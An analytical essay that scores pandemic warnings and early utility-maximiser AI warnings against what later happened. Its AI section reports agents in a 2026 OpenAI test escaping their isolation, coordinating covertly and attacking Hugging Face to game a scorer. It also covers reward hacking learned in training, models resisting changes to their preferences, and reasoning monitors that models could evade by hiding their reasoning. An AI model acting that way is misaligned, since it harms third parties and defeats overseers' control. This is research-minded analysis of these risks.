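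In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018), a research group in Baltimore, ran an exercise called Clade X, in which players acted out the US government's response to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population released a respiratory virus with genes from Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats. The virus killed 150 million people within a year. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* (2018) gave the same death toll, but over 20 months. Its headline used 900 million, the toll if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing.

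The center also published a report that month on which pathogens could cause a global catastrophe. It concluded that the most likely natural cause was an RNA virus that spreads through the air, a group that includes influenza and coronaviruses.

The center's next exercise, Event 201, took place in New York on 18 October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. This time the virus was a natural coronavirus. Adalja and Warmbrod (2019) wrote in *CAPS*, a fact sheet on the fictional disease, that the virus had lived in fruit bats for years before it infected pigs. Two days after the exercise, Avian Flu Diary (2019) quoted the scenario, which based the disease largely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus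 Pandemic Model* puts the fictional toll at 65 million deaths in 18 months.

British officials planned for influenza. In 2018 one of them wrote to Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, that "in any given year we estimate the likelihood of a pandemic to be 3%", and gave the same worst case of 750,000 deaths that planners had used before swine flu. She based the 3% on three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century.

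Virologists came closest to naming the virus. In March 2019 four researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology published a review of bat coronaviruses in China. They thought future outbreaks like SARS were highly likely to come from bats and had an increased probability of occurring in China. The World Health Organization (WHO) already listed SARS and MERS, a related disease that people catch from camels, as diseases in urgent need of research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", meaning a pathogen not yet known. Hallett calls COVID-19 a Disease X, but its virus is a close relative of the one that causes SARS. The WHO therefore deserves more credit for listing SARS than for adding "Disease X", which could hardly have been wrong.

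### Can an exercise be marked as a forecast?

In January 2020, news stories began to claim that Johns Hopkins experts had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus. Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* traces the claim to Event 201, a pandemic exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), the center replied that it "did not make a prediction" and that its modelling inputs were unlike the real virus.

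The reply is mostly fair. People who design an exercise choose a story that will expose problems, and an unlikely story can do that better than a likely one. They also have to invent details that nobody believes, such as the Brazilian pig farms where the Event 201 outbreak began. *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017) even puts dates on a fictional pandemic for public health communicators to practise on. It would be silly to mark it down for each of those years that passes without a pandemic.

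Anyone who treats scenarios as forecasts has to count all of them. ContagionLive's *Clade X Simulation Reveals United States Is Not Prepared for Severe Pandemics* describes two earlier exercises, Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm, both of which imagined terrorists using smallpox. Across those two, the SPARS scenario, Clade X and Event 201, the center and its partners had imagined three attacks and two outbreaks of a new coronavirus. Only one of the five, Event 201, resembled what happened soon afterwards. Praising it alone is like judging the man who announces a pandemic every ten years only by the one that came.

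Pandemic exercises come with claims that can be judged as forecasts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page for its *Event 201* exercise says experts agree that it is "only a matter of time" before an epidemic becomes a catastrophic pandemic. This is a weak forecast because it gives no date and hardly anyone would have bet against it.

People who prepare for one scenario usually assume their preparations will work for other events of the same kind. Hallett found that British officials treated their influenza scenario as representative of every pandemic. COVID-19 tested that assumption because it wasn't influenza.

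### Five warnings, marked several ways

The table treats the two exercises as if they were forecasts and assumes, for now, that the virus came from an animal with no laboratory involved. It includes two scenarios from the British government's 2019 risk assessment, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new infectious disease.

The five features are the type of virus, its natural origin, its spread through the air, its worldwide reach, and a death toll within a factor of ten of the real one. A feature the warner never mentioned gets half a mark. The death tolls in the two exercises are compared with the 22 million, and those in the British scenarios with the 225,668 UK deaths Hallett gives.

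| Warning | Right in every detail? | Features out of 5 | Death toll | Improvement on the baseline | Would the advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X | No | 3 | 7 times too high | No probability to score | Mostly |
| Event 201 | No | 5 | 3 times too high | No probability to score | Mostly |
| UK influenza scenario | No | 4 | 4 times too high | Zero for "a pandemic" | Partly |
| UK new-disease scenario | No | 3 | 1,100 times too low | No probability to score | Right measures, tiny scale |
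| Bat coronavirus review | Yes | 4 | None given | Probably positive, but no number | Depends on the origin |

Under all-or-nothing marking, only the bat coronavirus review passes, partly because it did not specify a size or date. Counting the features each warning got right puts Event 201 first. Clade X, which involved an engineered virus, scores two marks lower than Event 201 on features but about the same on advice.

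The mark for size depends on which count of COVID-19 deaths the judge accepts. Clade X's death toll is 21 times the official count of 7 million, so on that count it drops to two marks. Both exercises also projected their deaths within two years, faster than COVID-19's occurred, so comparing total deaths makes the projections look more accurate than they were.

Only the influenza planners gave a probability, and they took their 3% directly from past frequency, so they get no credit under the baseline formula for expecting a pandemic. They do worse if the judge asks about "a coronavirus pandemic", because they had decided that it didn't need a scenario.

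Each of the two British scenarios was partly right. One described a pandemic of roughly the right size but with the wrong virus, while the other, which drew on data from SARS, involved a close relative of the right virus but only 200 deaths. Averaging their scores would give the British government a respectable grade and hide the fact that nobody had planned for a coronavirus pandemic.

With the figure of 200 deaths, officials also made a warning more definite than the experts had. In 2013 an advisory committee had told the health department that an outbreak like SARS was "likely", but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department used SARS as its only model for the worst case. SARS infected about 8,000 people, few of them without symptoms, whereas people often caught and spread COVID-19 without having symptoms. The Event 201 scenario was also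 based on SARS, but it changed this feature of the disease.

### The engineered-pathogen claim

One view is that COVID-19 vindicated the people who ranked pandemics among the greatest dangers, whatever kind of virus they had in mind. They correctly warned that a pandemic could bring the world to a halt and that governments were neglecting the risk.

The first claim earns less credit than it seems to. Since 2005, British risk assessments had consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk, so anybody who ranked pandemics highly was agreeing with the government. The second claim earns more credit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) calls the widespread belief that the UK was among the best-prepared countries "dangerously mistaken". The board that was supposed to improve Britain's readiness for influenza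 did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

The Johns Hopkins record on this point is mixed. Pearce (2019), in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, summed up the lesson of all the center's exercises as "We are nowhere near prepared." But the university's school of public health, which includes the center, also helped produce a 2019 index that ranked the UK very highly for health security. British ministers took comfort from the ranking, although a country can rank highly and still be badly prepared if the others are worse.

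The opposing view is that COVID-19 did not support the claim about engineered pathogens, and may have weakened it. Whether it weakened the claim depends on what exactly the warner claimed. Suppose that under one theory people will engineer five in six future pandemics, and under another they will engineer one in twenty. Someone who thought these theories equally likely should be only about 15% sure of the first after one natural pandemic.

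The existential-risk argument, though, is mostly that engineered pandemics could be far more severe than natural ones. Believers and skeptics would both have expected the next pandemic to be natural, so COVID-19 does not test this claim. Hallett similarly writes that laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse are rarer than spillover from animals, but that the consequences "may be just as lethal".

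People who stressed engineered viruses did not necessarily ignore natural ones. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on existential risk, paid for Event 201.

### Warnings of laboratory accidents

Nobody can yet give a final score to warnings of a laboratory accident, because the origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 an expert group that advises the WHO reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. The group would not rule out a laboratory origin, because China had not shared information it had requested.

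If somebody engineered the virus, Clade X gains a feature mark and Event 201 loses one, so they tie on four. If a wild virus escaped from a laboratory that had collected it, Rees was right about "bioerror" but Clade X was still wrong about engineering. The mark for the bat coronavirus review changes too, because the review recommended more research on bat coronaviruses to provide early warning of outbreaks. That advice was sensible if the virus came from an animal, but dangerous if it escaped from research of that kind.

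A judge could publish a warner's score for each possible origin of the virus instead of choosing one. Suppose a warner accepts the historical rate of 33% per decade for natural pandemics and adds a 5% chance of one that starts with a laboratory accident, for which the baseline is 1%. She earns log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, if the virus came from a laboratory and zero if it did not. Someone who accepts Pinker's reported 60% probability of a laboratory leak would calculate an expected score of about 1.4 bits. But that average mostly reflects the judge's opinion about the origin, so nobody should use it as evidence that the warner was right.

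The baseline also depends on how the judge classifies the influenza pandemic of 1977 and 1978. Hallett's list of past pandemics, which starts in 1889, includes this one, which killed about 700,000 people and probably did not come from an animal. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely matched strains from around 1950. If the judge counts it as an accident, the past frequency is one accidental pandemic in 130 years, or about 7% per decade. The warner's 5% would then be below the baseline, and she would lose 0.6 bits if a laboratory turned out to be the source of COVID-19.

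Hallett notes that people are less likely to publicly acknowledge accidents and misuse than spillover from animals. If so, people who warn about laboratories will tend to get less credit than they have earned, and a count of confirmed accidents will understate the danger.

### Marking by usefulness

Marking by usefulness avoids the origin question for many kinds of advice, because the mark depends on how much harm the recommended preparation would have prevented:

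Usefulness = harm without the preparation − harm with it

The judge should then subtract the cost of the preparation and score the advice as if people had followed it, since a warner can't be blamed for being ignored.

Under this scheme, whether a virus was engineered or natural can make almost no difference. The first of the six policy goals from Clade X was the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months. Only one of the six, controlling research that raises the risk of a pandemic, depends on where a virus comes from.

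Advice can also fail for reasons unrelated to the virus. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) reports that the players quickly argued against travel bans. Julie Gerberding, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who played that role again, called them "not effective, impractical and potentially harmful". Hallett heard evidence that early border restrictions, together with testing and quarantine, helped Taiwan limit the spread of COVID-19. This suggests that the players' advice was wrong for at least some countries, although the bans they discussed were not combined with testing and quarantine.

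Usefulness in hindsight is different from good judgment beforehand. In this invented example, a government can afford only one of two stockpiles.

| Stockpile | Harm prevented if influenza comes | Harm prevented if a coronavirus comes | Expected, if influenza is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza drugs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Masks and tests | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The influenza drugs are the better purchase if the chance of influenza is above 60%. Nearly every respiratory pandemic on Hallett's list before COVID-19 was influenza, so a planner could reasonably have bought the drugs, even though they then did nothing. Giving the planner no credit would punish bad luck. But the example also shows why general measures deserve extra weight, since a planner who doubts her 80% estimate gives up only 2 units by choosing them.

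### Britain's "wrong pandemic"

Hallett concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic", but her evidence shows that it would not have been ready for an influenza pandemic either.

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an idea that people in the system summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country. It aimed to cope with hundreds of thousands of extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It did not mention suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make an epidemic shrink, and the government virtually abandoned it in 2020.

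Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an obvious interest in saying so, having been responsible for the strategy since July 2018. But his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed about the doctrine, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. If they are right, most of the harm came from the plan's goal and relatively little from the choice of virus. A government that had planned to suppress influenza would have had to build at least some of the testing and isolation capacity it later needed.

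The two errors may not have been separate. Influenza passes from person to person faster than SARS did, which makes contact tracing harder, so planning for influenza probably encouraged officials to think containment was hopeless.

The exercises support Hallett's criticism of how Britain used its warnings. In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice, about a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea's experience in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed only some of them.

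In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic that killed between 200,000 and 400,000 people in the UK. The report on the exercise warned that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. In June 2020, 14 of the report's 22 detailed lessons had still not been fully acted on.

Exercise Alice covered a coronavirus on a small scale, and the other exercise covered a pandemic with the wrong virus. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, combined the two and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Exercise Alice would still get a high mark for usefulness, because the actions it identified were close to what the country needed four years later. The failure to carry them out should count against the people responsible.

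South Korea and Taiwan offer some evidence of what following such advice could achieve. After MERS, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan's experience with SARS helped it identify and quarantine people within days. Both had prepared for an earlier coronavirus, which turned out to be a better guide to COVID-19 than influenza. Both differ from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how many British lives the same preparation would have saved.

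Hallett accepts expert evidence that it would have been unreasonable to expect the UK to be "fully prepared" for an unknown virus on this scale. But she rejects the claim that COVID-19 was impossible to foresee. She thinks SARS and MERS should have led officials to consider a coronavirus pandemic.

### What carried over

Influenza drugs are the clearest example of preparation that depended on the form of the threat. Britain had stockpiled antivirals such as Tamiflu, which blocks an enzyme that influenza viruses use to escape from infected cells. Coronaviruses don't have this enzyme, so the drug could not work against COVID-19. Influenza vaccines would not work against it either, however quickly factories could make them.

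Protective equipment stockpiled for influenza was also useful against COVID-19, because a mask filters particles of any virus. The health department's most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that the equipment never ran out nationally, although some places had shortages and staff there sometimes had to use the wrong kind. Hancock blamed the difficulty of getting supplies out of the stockpile quickly. An influenza planner therefore deserves credit for recommending the stockpile, but hospitals also needed the equipment delivered quickly.

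Vaccine platforms carried over even better. A platform delivers genetic instructions, and scientists can reuse it by changing those instructions. Oxford researchers had already tested a MERS vaccine that used a harmless chimpanzee virus as the carrier, and in early 2020 they put a gene from the new coronavirus into the same carrier. Work on MERS had also shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize, and the makers of the main mRNA vaccines used that method.

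Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccine doses on 8 December 2020, about a year after the first known cases. The Event 201 script had ruled out any vaccine in the first year, and the Clade X players had assumed that one was likely a year away. These assumptions were too pessimistic or only just right, but both groups also recommended investing in faster vaccine development, and that advice was better than their assumptions.

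Judging warnings by their usefulness can also give credit to ones that had nothing to do with pandemics. In 2019 the British government diverted staff and money from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which set back work on care homes and hospital capacity. But ministers told the Inquiry that the operation had also helped the response to COVID-19 by bringing in about 15,000 extra staff and improving both stocks of critical medicines and the government's knowledge of supply chains.

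Anyone who judged warnings only by their usefulness would have to give some credit for COVID-19 to people who had warned about a no-deal Brexit, because their advice turned out to help. Yet nobody would say that they had foreseen the pandemic.

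## Warnings about utility-maximising AI judged against language models

Warnings about utility-maximising AI mostly concern machines far more capable than any that exist, so most can't yet be checked against the event they predicted, as the pandemic warnings can. A judge in late 2026 has to compare each claim with the language models that were developed instead.

### What the early warnings claimed

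In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, gather resources and stop people from changing their goals. He also expected them to turn their goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that the system can choose the outcome with the highest one.

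Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the worry to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a machine could be dangerous even if harming people was not its goal. He also described machines that satisfy the wording of a goal in a way their makers would hate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to explain in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) why an advanced machine would have a utility function. In an example he takes from Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will keep paying for taxis and end up where he started. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another strategy is strictly better by the person's own standards. He argues that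 we can view anyone who avoids all such strategies as having consistent utilities. He also says that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, and that we can't infer a machine's goals from the argument.

These works contain at least four separate claims:

- An advanced AI will act like a utility maximiser.
- Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful, so an advanced AI will seek them.
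- Human values are very hard to specify in a form that a machine could safely pursue.
- An AI will exploit the letter of its objective, even when its makers plainly meant something else.

None of these warnings includes a date, so their timing can't be graded. They apply to "sufficiently advanced" AI, and nobody defined that phrase precisely enough to tell when a system qualifies.

### Must an intelligent system maximise utility?

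Taken literally, the claim about utility maximisers can't turn out false. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* repeats the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always write one that gives its top score to whatever the system did. By this standard, even a creature twitching on the ground is a utility maximiser, so the claim gets no credit under the baseline formula.

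The claim that advanced AI will maximise utility has to be narrower to earn credit. It could mean that these systems will have stable preferences about the state of the world, and that we could use those preferences to predict what they do in new situations.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove the narrower claim. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in London and a job in Paris, and would still have none if the Paris job paid slightly more. It prefers the better-paid Paris job to the ordinary one. No utility function fits these preferences, because the London job would need the same utility as both Paris jobs, which must have different utilities.

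Such an agent might swap the better-paid Paris job for London, then swap London for the ordinary Paris job, and lose the pay rise for nothing. But it can avoid this without having a utility function, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

One critic of the essay replied that the policy is irrational, because once the agent has the London job, the better-paid Paris job is gone and should no longer matter. The essay's defence, which seems right, is that an advanced AI could follow the policy anyway, and that this is enough to defeat the argument that it must maximise utility. A defender of a more modest version wrote that the standard prediction was only that AIs will be coherent enough that "we can't rely on incoherence in order to shut them down". This version is testable, but it is a claim about practice that no theorem establishes.

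The other warnings don't depend on the claim about utility maximisers. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that the coherence arguments still imply a pressure on systems to pursue goals, but that there is reason to worry about AI without them. A system that pursues goals better than we do is a serious risk if its goals differ from ours, whether or not its preferences satisfy every axiom.

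### Two measurements of coherence

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how coherent language models are, and their results seem to conflict.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and made them choose one. They repeated the choices with the order reversed, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

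P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The researchers also looked for preference cycles like the one with the three cities. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

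This gives some support to the old prediction, because nobody programmed the models to have consistent preferences. But most of the evidence consists of one-letter answers to questions about imaginary events. A model that had learned from its training text what people usually consider good or bad could rank 500 events consistently without trying to bring any of them about.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

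Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 0. One model always answers 3, and another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model, whose error is all bias, and 100% for the second, whose error is all variance.

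A utility maximiser with the wrong goal should make errors like those of the model that always says 3. The researchers tested this on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more their errors came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern.

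The effect of size was mixed. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, they improved faster at identifying the right destination than at staying on course. The old warnings described nearly the reverse, an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal.

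Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.40 to 0.04 and variance from 0.20 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 33% to 60%, although its total error falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

The two studies can both be right, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make inconsistent errors. The warnings assumed that a model would pursue the same goal across tasks, which neither study tests. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate where the objective and people's wishes differ.

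The mark for form also depends on when the judge gives it. In early 2023 most people knew language models as chatbots, which looked little like Omohundro's systems. By 2026 companies were running the same kind of model as agents, programs that work on a computer for hours and choose their next steps. These agents are closer to what the warners described, but that doesn't make them utility maximisers.

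### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing several models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, with their usual safeguards reduced to see what they could do. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions.

Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what happened next. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

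Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

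The claim that AI will exploit the letter of its objective holds up well here. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse tells to fill a cauldron and which floods the room. The agents in July differed from the broom, which took its instruction too literally. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, more like students who cheat in an exam.

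OpenAI's explanation is that training had rewarded cheating. Its researchers found that agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and grading code during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the habit. This is close to what the warnings described, a machine that optimises what its makers measure instead of what they want.

The incident also fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly specified objectives. Random errors would not have sent hundreds of agents in the same direction. But the agents were copying one another, so a judge shouldn't count them as 700 independent pieces of evidence. There was also plenty of variance in their behaviour. Agents got in one another's way, and some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

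The claim about resources and self-preservation fits the evidence less well. As it predicted, the agents gathered resources, including passwords, access and information, and OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. But Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early.

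A defender could say that those agents sacrificed themselves because they wanted the group to succeed. This may be true, but a theory that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice gets no credit for either until somebody states in advance which to expect.

Omohundro also predicted that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. The agents spent days trying to corrupt the scorer. This doesn't support his prediction, though he might answer that it doesn't test it either, because the scorer belonged to OpenAI and wasn't part of the agents.

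Earlier accounts played down the agents' intentions. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models hadn't known they were hacking, which METR's later findings make hard to accept. But the absence of malice doesn't count against the warnings, because Omohundro opened his paper by arguing that harmless goals don't guarantee harmless systems. A commenter on Cotra's essay wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, which the warners would say is the behaviour that worried them.

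METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, and they relied on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain why it acts, so the motive for the attack is less clear than its scale.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

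The longest argument has been about the claim that human values are hard to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that language models have made part of the problem much easier than MIRI's researchers expected.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of specifying what we want with a story about a genie. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the genie throws her out. To get what he wants, the man would have to specify that she should be alive, unhurt and so on without end. Barnett points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

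Barnett expected a standard reply that the warnings were always about whether a machine would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, citing Bostrom's book, gives the example that people use contraceptives even though they understand that sex evolved for reproduction. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions without adopting them.

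Barnett accepts this and says his point is different. He separates three things:

1. The machine understands human values.
2. People have a usable function that tells them how good any outcome is.
3. The machine cares about making that function as high as possible.

MIRI's researchers thought that understanding alone was not enough, and that getting a machine to care would be hard. Barnett cites evidence that they also expected trouble with the usable function. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk he described two critical jobs, designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result to the part of the machine that acts. Barnett thinks the first job turned out easier than MIRI implied, because people can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good.

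Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 do so early, before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Barnett's argument is weaker if a machine searches for the outcome with the highest score. Suppose a value function badly overrates one plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it to rate ten plans has only about a 1% chance of getting a badly overrated one. A machine that searches a million plans for the best-rated one will find about a thousand that are badly overrated, and will probably choose one of them. Barnett replies that MIRI's own essays treated ordinary human judgement as the target, so it is unfair to demand something better now. That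 is a good answer about what MIRI wrote, but it doesn't make the function safe to maximise.

Asking a model about its values may also give a misleading picture of them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between outcomes that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly. The ratio itself means little, because forced choices between imaginary deaths are a strange way to discover anybody's values. But the disagreement between the two methods is a problem for Barnett, because his argument depends on getting a reliable answer by asking.

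The Hugging Face incident supports the reply about caring. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but knowing this rule didn't stop it from carrying on when another agent gave it permission without the authority to do so.

It is fairest to judge the warners' claim about describing human values separately from their claim about whether machines would care about them. As the warners predicted, nobody managed to write out human values by hand, and MIRI's own agenda recommended having machines learn them from data. The warners were mostly wrong about how hard it would be to get a usable description of human values before machines became very powerful. The claim about caring has some support, but only from systems still much weaker than the ones they had in mind.

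### Three views of the mark

| Claim | What had come by October 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acts like a utility maximiser | Consistent stated preferences, erratic errors on long tasks | Low, and still open |
| Seeks resources and self-preservation | Agents collected access and passwords, but some sacrificed their own runs | Right about resources, no credit yet for self-preservation |
| Human values are hard to specify | Models describe them well but don't reliably act on them | Mostly wrong about describing, partly right about caring |
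| Exploits the letter of its objective | Agents knowingly attacked another company to beat a test | High |

People who would give the warners substantial credit can compare them with Molina and Rowland, who were right that chlorine would destroy ozone but wrong about where and how. On this view, the utility maximiser was a simplified model used to argue that a machine optimising an imperfect measure will harm people as a side effect. Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" also supports their case, because models in the same test tended to compromise infrastructure when nothing counteracted the tendency, and OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in the public version of ChatGPT could make this more than 100 times less likely.

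Cotra goes further and feels that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She gives no scale for checking this judgement.

People who would give these warnings little credit can say that ordinary machine learning researchers had the same idea without thinking about utility maximisers. OpenAI's report reproduces a well-known example from a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Anyone who knew of that example could expect better programs to cheat in more elaborate ways.

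The warners' score depends heavily on whom we compare them with. Suppose, for example, that in 2014 their theory implied a 20% chance that AI agents cheating on a test would break into another company by the end of 2026, and that an informed person who had never heard the theory would have said 2%. The warners score log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. Against a researcher who had seen only the boat and said 15%, they score log₂(20/15), or 0.4 bits. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, since the boat came after Omohundro and Bostrom had written, but it is the right one for asking whether we need the theory of utility maximisers today.

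Others think it is too early to mark the warnings at all. The warnings were about systems that outclass people, and those do not exist, so marking them now is like marking the Parkfield forecast in 1986. This view is reasonable for the claim about extinction, but it has to apply to evidence on both sides. A defender who says that helpful chatbots are too weak to count against the warnings can't then present the Hugging Face agents, which are also far from outclassing people in general, as proof that the warnings were right. Likewise, a critic who dismisses those agents as too weak can't present helpful chatbots as proof that the warnings were wrong.

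The view also goes too far when applied to every claim. Barnett's dispute is about something that MIRI's researchers expected to be hard before powerful machines arrived, so we can judge that expectation now. Omohundro made his claim about "any design", so he can't excuse a failed prediction by saying he had another kind of machine in mind, though he can still say that today's machines aren't advanced enough.

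Bostrom warned that a machine might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. If so, good behaviour now is weak evidence of good behaviour later. It is still some evidence, because under the warners' theory some weak machines would misbehave openly, as some did.

### Did the preparations carry over?

Safety work designed for utility maximisers could be useful even if AI never takes that form, just as masks stockpiled for influenza were useful against a coronavirus.

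The problems described in the older warnings carried over to language models better than the proposed solutions did. In 2015 Soares and others wrote about "corrigibility", meaning a machine's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this and found that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, although they saw no evidence of models actively resisting a change. Larger models were also generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which the older warnings gave no reason to expect.

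OpenAI now uses rewards in training to teach its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. Getting models to do this is a corrigibility problem, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier mathematical work on utility functions contributed to the method.

Researchers also use utility functions to measure language models' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used them to find preferences that developers hadn't noticed, then retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. The theory was useful here even though it may describe the models poorly.

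The most promising protection at OpenAI depended on AI having arrived as language models. These models often reason in words, so another program can read their reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI had such monitors but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People planning for a machine that silently calculates expected utilities had no reason to prepare this kind of monitor. The monitors will also stop working if models learn to hide their reasoning or stop using words.

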